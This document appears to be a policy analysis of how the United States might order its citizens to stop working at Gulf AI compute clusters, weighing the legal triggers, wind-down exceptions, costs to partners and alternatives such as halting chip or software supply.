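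Much of the work at a cluster is the kind that METR tests. An agent could help trace silent arithmetic errors, like those in Meta's large job, by searching the logs, comparing servers and suggesting which ones to remove. It would still be very useful if it were right half the time, because the operator can check its suggestions by removing the suspect servers and seeing whether the errors stop.

A 50 per cent success rate is much less acceptable for changes that are hard to undo, such as a new data mixture. METR's harder tasks also have answers that evaluators can check, while a model learning slightly too slowly may have no obvious fault. Agents can tell a technician which cable to replace, but they cannot replace it themselves.

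AI developers already rely on agents for most of their programming. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The engineers increasingly direct and review the code instead of writing it line by line.

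These figures do not mean that a cluster could lose 90 per cent of its engineers, because Anthropic's engineers know what to ask for and can recognise a bad answer. An operator would lose those skills along with its most experienced Americans. Agents would help the remaining staff cover more of the vacant posts. In the example with 40 per cent Americans, if agents let colleagues cover three-quarters of the 120 vacancies instead of half, 30 posts would stay open, and the operator could fill them in three months.

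Agents also improve in the time it takes to hire people. METR found that the length of the tasks they can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for the six months in the example, task length would grow from 27 hours to about 85. An order that caused serious damage in early 2027 might therefore cause much less by the end of that year, unless the work had also become harder.

#### Who controls the agents

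The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A broad ban on support would make these companies stop serving the cluster the same day the American engineers left. They can also refuse customers without an order from the US government. Since September 2025, Anthropic has declined to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based.

The operator could instead run a model whose weights anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how far such models trail the best closed models the public can use. It puts China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six.

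At METR's rate of improvement, a model three months behind could handle tasks that take a person about 15 hours, instead of 27. One six months behind could handle tasks of about eight and a half hours, which is still a full working day. The conversion is rough because Raschka and METR used different tests. Nobody can withdraw a model that the operator has already copied. If each copy needed 16 chips, 200 copies would occupy about 3 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster.

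Washington could deny a Gulf operator the best AI help, but not all AI help, because the operator could download open models in advance. The gap in quality might matter most for the hardest problems. A sensible operator would download several models, test them on its own system and give them the American engineers' notes while those engineers were still there to correct mistakes. It would also need to limit what the agents could change, since an agent with full control of the cluster could do as much harm as a careless administrator.

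### Would allies hold back their own people?

A US-person control would be much stronger if Britain, France, Canada and other allies also barred their engineers from this work. None of them appears to have a rule against working on commercial AI in a partner country, though several restrict help with weapons or foreign armed forces.

Germany's foreign trade regulation is probably the closest in form to the US-person controls. It can require German nationals to get permission for technical assistance they give outside the EU when it relates to such things as weapons of mass destruction or military uses in embargoed countries. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation has a similar control, but it depends on place rather than nationality. It covers people who help from inside the EU and EU residents who travel abroad to help. A French engineer who has moved to Abu Dhabi would normally be outside it.

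Britain also controls technical assistance with weapons of mass destruction, including some that its nationals give abroad. Taiwan requires people who have worked on certain government-funded technologies to get approval before they travel to China. That rule protects Taiwanese secrets from China and would not stop a chip engineer from taking a job in Dubai.

Australia passed a law in 2024, after reports that Western pilots had trained Chinese forces, that requires former defence staff to get permission before working for many foreign armed forces and governments. Other Australians need permission to give certain kinds of military training. Violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The law shows that a US ally will restrict its citizens' work abroad when it sees a danger to its own forces. But an Australian with no defence background could still help train a commercial AI model in Riyadh.

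Allied governments also have commercial reasons not to join US restrictions. Humain and Cohere announced their partnership during a visit to Saudi Arabia by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026). Mistral has a deal with Humain worth hundreds of millions. If Americans had to leave, these companies could win the work that American companies lost, and their governments would need a strong reason to forbid it. Evidence that the cluster was helping China's armed forces might persuade them, but a general American wish to keep the lead in AI probably would not.

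Even allies that agreed to match a US control might act too late. The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, but Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. Both applied to equipment, not people. If allies took as long to restrict their engineers, the operator in the 40 per cent example would have filled its 60 posts, partly with allied citizens, before the rules began.

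## How could such a rule be written, and what would using it cost?

Depending on its wording, a stop-work rule could remove fifteen people from a Gulf cluster or two hundred. A rule against one company's AI training work would do the least harm to Americans and to relations with the host state. A ban on all help to a site would stop far more work, but it would give employers across the region a reason to hire fewer Americans. It is doubtful that the US government has the legal authority to impose either rule at an ordinary commercial cluster.

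### What should trigger the rule?

A rule triggered by a company's name is the easiest for an engineer to follow, because she only has to know whom she works for. BIS already keeps lists of named companies, including the July 2026 rule's list of those that may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. But a named company can move its work to an affiliate. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap in the Entity List by extending each listing to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" about six weeks later, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. A rule on US persons could include the same ownership test, though an engineer may struggle to find out who owns a Gulf investment company.

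A rule that names a place would be almost as clear, at least for people who work on site. But a rule that named the Abu Dhabi campus would cover every tenant, including American developers, and the host company could move its own training to another building.

BIS could use a compute threshold to exempt small projects. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses one, but that rule applies to companies that can count their chips. A technician who replaces network cables may not know how many operations a training run will need. Developers also keep learning to train equally good models with less computing power, so each year more of these models would fall below a fixed threshold.

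The last option is to base the rule on a purpose, such as designing weapons or serving an intelligence agency. This option fits the existing statute best, but it is the hardest for an engineer to apply because she would have to judge what her employer intends.

BIS could combine these by investigating a project's purpose and scale itself and then publishing a name. The engineer would not have to investigate, and the rule would still apply only to projects that worried the government.

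### Which work should it cover?

A ban on all support would be simple to explain, but it would also stop an American from repairing a cooling pump or running the payroll. A ban on training work alone would avoid most of that, but some jobs would be hard to classify. If a cluster trains a model in the morning and answers users' questions in the afternoon, replacing one of its servers supports both uses.

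Senator Josh Hawley's bill on China proposes a very broad ban. According to AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), it would prohibit US persons from AI research, development and technology transfer with Chinese "entities of concern" and restrict financial interests. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that the bill could stifle American innovation and hurt the country's technical lead. The objection would be stronger against a similar ban covering the Gulf, where American companies have more business to lose.

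A workable compromise would cover writing or correcting training code, choosing the data, directing the training run and fixing faults specific to it. It would exclude work on building services, routine repairs and running finished models.

### Should it exempt the staff of American companies?

BIS's chipmaking notice exempts individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in Country Groups A:5 and A:6. Copying that exemption into an AI rule would defeat most of the rule's purpose.

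Suppose a cluster in Abu Dhabi has 100,000 chips. An American cloud company runs 80,000 of them for an American AI developer, and a local company uses the other 20,000 to train its own model. (According to press reports in May 2025, G42 would get about the same share, a fifth, of the chips planned for the UAE.) Two hundred US persons work on the cluster, including those who log in from the United States. The American companies employ 160 of them, and the local company employs the other 40.

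The exemption would cover the 160 at once. Because the UAE joined A:5 in July 2026, the exemption would also cover the other 40, unless a Chinese company owned most of their employer. At a Saudi cluster, it would still cover the American companies' staff but not Americans at Humain, because Saudi Arabia is not in either group.

The American companies would still need licences, as US toolmakers do under the chipmaking notice. But a subsidiary incorporated in the UAE is not a US person. If it held the contract, the exempt American engineers could keep working for it, and the rule would stop only the help its parent gave in its own name.

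For an AI cluster, BIS could apply the rule to both the company and its staff, and let a single company licence cover everyone who works under it. Engineers would not have to apply individually, and the company could not avoid the rule by moving the contract to a subsidiary.

### Letting people stop safely

The 2022 notice gave Americans five days. The November 2026 rule gave companies 90 days for data centres that already served Chinese customers and, as Morrison Foerster note, 30 days for qualifying shipments already on their way. A long wind-down lets an employer have Americans train their successors, which would undo much of the rule's effect. If the wind-down is very short, people might leave without closing their accounts or reporting a known security fault.

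The main reason for a special exception is to protect model weights. If an American developer's engineers had to leave immediately, a copy of an unfinished model might remain on disks in Abu Dhabi with nobody watching for intruders. Encrypting it, revoking passwords and checking the access logs are services, so a broad ban on support could forbid the work that keeps the weights from being stolen. Shutting down thousands of liquid-cooled servers in the wrong order could also damage equipment or injure someone.

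This kind of exception has precedents. BIS made a similar allowance in May 2026 for data centres that might hold unlicensed chips, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains. The Treasury went further in separating safety from production in Venezuela, where from April 2020 it let Chevron and four oil-service companies do the work needed to maintain safety and preserve their assets, but not drill.

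An AI rule could similarly stop training work within five days and allow 30 more days for securing weights, closing accounts and shutting systems down. It should not encourage Americans to delete the local company's own model, since that could be a crime in the host state. It would also have to let Americans warn their successors about dangers without teaching them how to continue the training run, and BIS would find that distinction very hard to enforce.

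### How strict should licensing be?

Licence policy is the easiest part of the rule to adjust later. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau, without removing the licence requirement.

Under the eCFR text for the chipmaking notice, officials are to weigh the technology level, the customers, the applicant's compliance plans and "contract sanctity", meaning respect for existing contracts. These criteria are sensible for a partner country. But speed matters more for people than for goods, because an engineer may lose her job while an application is pending. The July 2026 rule on the UAE gives officials 30 days to decide whether to approve a company for chips, and the same deadline would help here.

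### Two model rules

A narrow rule might read:

1. Without a licence, no US person may direct, write code for or solve faults in a training run of more than 10^26 operations for Company X, or for any company in which it owns half or more.
2. This does not cover building services, routine hardware repair or the running of finished models.
3. Covered work must stop within five days. For 30 days after that, US persons may secure weights and shut systems down safely.
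4. BIS will consider applications case by case and decide within 30 days.

A broad rule might read:

1. Without a licence, no US person may perform any service that she knows may assist a data centre in Country Y with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips.
2. This applies to every employer, including American companies, and to remote work.
3. All work must stop within five days, except what is needed to secure weights, prevent injury or shut systems down.
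4. BIS will presume against granting licences.

If Company X is the local company in the example and Country Y is the UAE, the rules have very different effects.

| Who is working, and on what | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| American researcher on the local company's training run | Must stop | Must stop |
| American who replaces the local company's failed servers | May continue | Must stop |
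| Nvidia engineer in California who helps to debug the local run | Must stop | Must stop |
| American cloud engineer serving the American developer | May continue | Must stop |
| Indian engineer employed in Abu Dhabi by the local company | May continue | May continue |

If 15 of the local company's 40 Americans work on its training run, the narrow rule removes 15 of the 200 US persons, plus any outside engineers who help with the run. The broad rule removes all 200, which leaves the American developer without the staff for 80,000 chips, even though the government was probably not concerned about that developer.

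The local company could evade the narrow rule by reassigning its 15 Americans to "routine" work and still asking for their advice. BIS would need evidence from inside the company to know whether they had stopped giving it.

### The cost to Americans and their employers

Some companies would stop more work than the rule required, as some did in 2022. A cloud company that had to leave one Emirati site might also pause work at its other sites until its lawyers had reviewed the notice.

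Foreign employers might then avoid Americans altogether. No figures appear to exist on whether chip companies did this after October 2022, but other American laws have had similar effects. After Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act in 2010, which makes foreign banks report their American customers, some banks closed those customers' accounts or refused to open new ones. After Congress put commercial satellites under arms-export rules in 1999, a French company sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them.

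Employers in the UAE could fairly easily avoid hiring Americans for most jobs. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) cites a workforce report's estimate that only about 15 per cent of the country's AI talent was educated there. Emirati employers already recruit most of their specialists from abroad, so they could choose a Canadian over an equally good American. They would be slower to give up Americans with rare experience of frontier training, but they could pair each one with a non-American colleague who learned the same job.

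Dual nationals would have fewer ways to protect themselves. An Emirati engineer who was born in Texas while her father studied there is a US citizen, even if she left as a baby. A broad rule could bar her from the most important technology project in her own country. The rule could exempt host-state nationals who live there permanently, but the host state could then offer citizenship to the American engineers it most wanted to keep.

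### The cost to relations with partners

In July 2026 BIS justified its favourable treatment of the UAE by citing the country's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which the Federal Register notice values at over $1 trillion. An order to leave an Emirati cluster would put some of that cooperation at risk. The UAE has resisted American security conditions before. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying F-35 fighter jets, complaining about the restrictions attached.

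Other partners, such as Saudi Arabia, might also conclude that American operators are a liability and offer their next contracts to companies from Canada or China. Gulf investors are already diversifying. Just Security reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor, has increased its commitment to a data centre near Paris anchored by Mistral.

A narrow rule with a published reason would do less damage than a broad one. If BIS restricted a Gulf company and published evidence that it was training models for Chinese military intelligence, other Gulf companies could avoid the same restriction by refusing such work. They could do little to avoid a rule that applied to every large cluster in their country.

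### Would a threat work better?

Washington avoids most of these drawbacks if threatening restrictions is enough. By early 2024, with its access to American chips in doubt and members of Congress calling for restrictions, G42 had said it was removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April. The pressure produced concessions without an order to any company's staff, but it did not end American doubts. Just Security says G42's reported ties to Huawei may still have worried the State Department later.

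Research on sanctions supports this. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found in 2003 that many disputes end at the threat stage, and that these bring larger concessions than disputes in which a government imposes sanctions. This is partly because governments that depend heavily on the United States have more reason to settle early, so those that end up sanctioned are more likely to be stubborn.

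A threat also gives the target time to prepare. If officials warned a Gulf operator in January that Americans might have to leave in June, it could spend five months copying their notes and hiring people who could replace them. A private warning with a short deadline would leave less time, but an operator that had followed the events of 2022 might already have started preparing.

The threat must also be believable. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* describes how BIS suspended a major control after a deal with Beijing. A Gulf government could conclude from this that Washington uses new controls to bargain and will withdraw them in exchange for the right concessions. It would then be less afraid of a permanent ban, though it might also be more willing to negotiate.

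Using the power once would probably weaken it. Russia's bank cards show how this can happen. In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks because of American sanctions. Russia then built its own system to process domestic card payments. When both companies left Russia in March 2022, their cards issued by Russian banks stopped working abroad but still worked in Russia.

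Engineers are harder to replace than a payment network in one respect, because frontier methods keep changing and new experience comes mostly from leading companies. A host state that prepared to lose its current American engineers could still fall behind if it couldn't recruit new ones. But running a cluster day to day is more like card processing, and a second order would probably interrupt it much less.

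### Staff, chips or software?

Washington could also stop selling chips to a cluster or make American suppliers end their software support.

| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw US persons | Days at American companies; uncertain for host-state employees | BIS can lift the order in a day, but some people will have taken other jobs | US persons only, whatever equipment they use |
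| Halt chip supply | Shipments stop at once; installed chips keep working | Sales can resume unless the buyer has changed supplier | Any buyer of American chips, whatever its staff's nationality |
| Halt software support | Minutes for online services; months for software already copied | Accounts can reopen quickly if the data survive | Customers of American suppliers; downloaded copies keep running |

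The measures overlap. A broad ban on support would also end software help from Nvidia and Oracle, while the narrow model rule would end only their help with the named company's training run.

The best choice depends on how much of the cluster has been built. Halting chip supply would hurt a host state that had built 200 megawatts of a planned gigawatt, but it would do little to a finished cluster until the chips wore out or became obsolete. Withdrawing staff and software would disrupt a finished cluster much sooner.

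The US government could also use chip access as leverage without writing a new rule, because G42's licence-free access is due to expire in April 2027. Officials who wanted a concession could delay renewing it, and every American engineer could keep working. This would alarm foreign employers less than a rule about people, and it would not force American citizens to choose between their jobs and the law.

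### Does it matter where the cluster is?

Some analysts and officials think that American control of companies, chips and money matters more than a cluster's location. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* makes this argument in detail about American AI developers. A developer trying to escape Washington's control would have to move its chips, money and intellectual property, and the government could block all three. Even if it had data centres abroad, it would need new chips from manufacturers that depend on American technology. Redwood Research concedes that individuals could leave, but doubts they would remember enough to compete.

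The White House made a related argument for the Gulf deals. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said American companies would run, host and maintain the vast majority of the chips in the UAE, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of technology interviews. David Sacks, another adviser, told The National (2025) that Gulf partners would honour their security agreements and that inspectors could easily track the servers. The Carnegie Endowment also saw more security in joint ventures or subsidiaries for which an American company is accountable. It accepted that a state might seize several data centres to train one large model, but thought combining them would not be straightforward.

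Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), by contrast, argues that a data center's location matters whoever owns it. Foreign spies or insiders could steal model weights, a host state could use its own laws to demand data, and the United States could come to depend on sites it cannot quickly replace. An enemy can also bomb the sites, as Iran did in March 2026. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told the AI news site Transformer that weights would probably be "significantly harder" to secure abroad.

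It is uncertain how much harder theft would be if a cluster were in the United States instead of the UAE. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes a visit to a G42 data centre. G42 and Microsoft said its security matched typical American commercial standards. The visitors found no evidence against this, but they questioned whether such standards would stop a hostile state in either country. Part of the risk of theft would therefore remain if the same cluster were in Texas.

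Redwood Research's argument also fits a departing American developer better than a Gulf company that hires American engineers. A Gulf state has its own money, and G42 can currently buy advanced chips without a licence. The point about intellectual property is weaker too. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubted that export rules covered model weights. In November 2026, BIS abolished the separate classification that would have controlled the weights, though trade-secret law still protects them.

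The two sides are closer than they seem. Brookings does not oppose all foreign hosting and agrees that the risks vary with who operates the site. While American operators are there, they can refuse a suspicious customer, watch for theft and shut down a run. If Washington orders them to leave, the chips stay in the host country, along with any weights they did not have time to remove.
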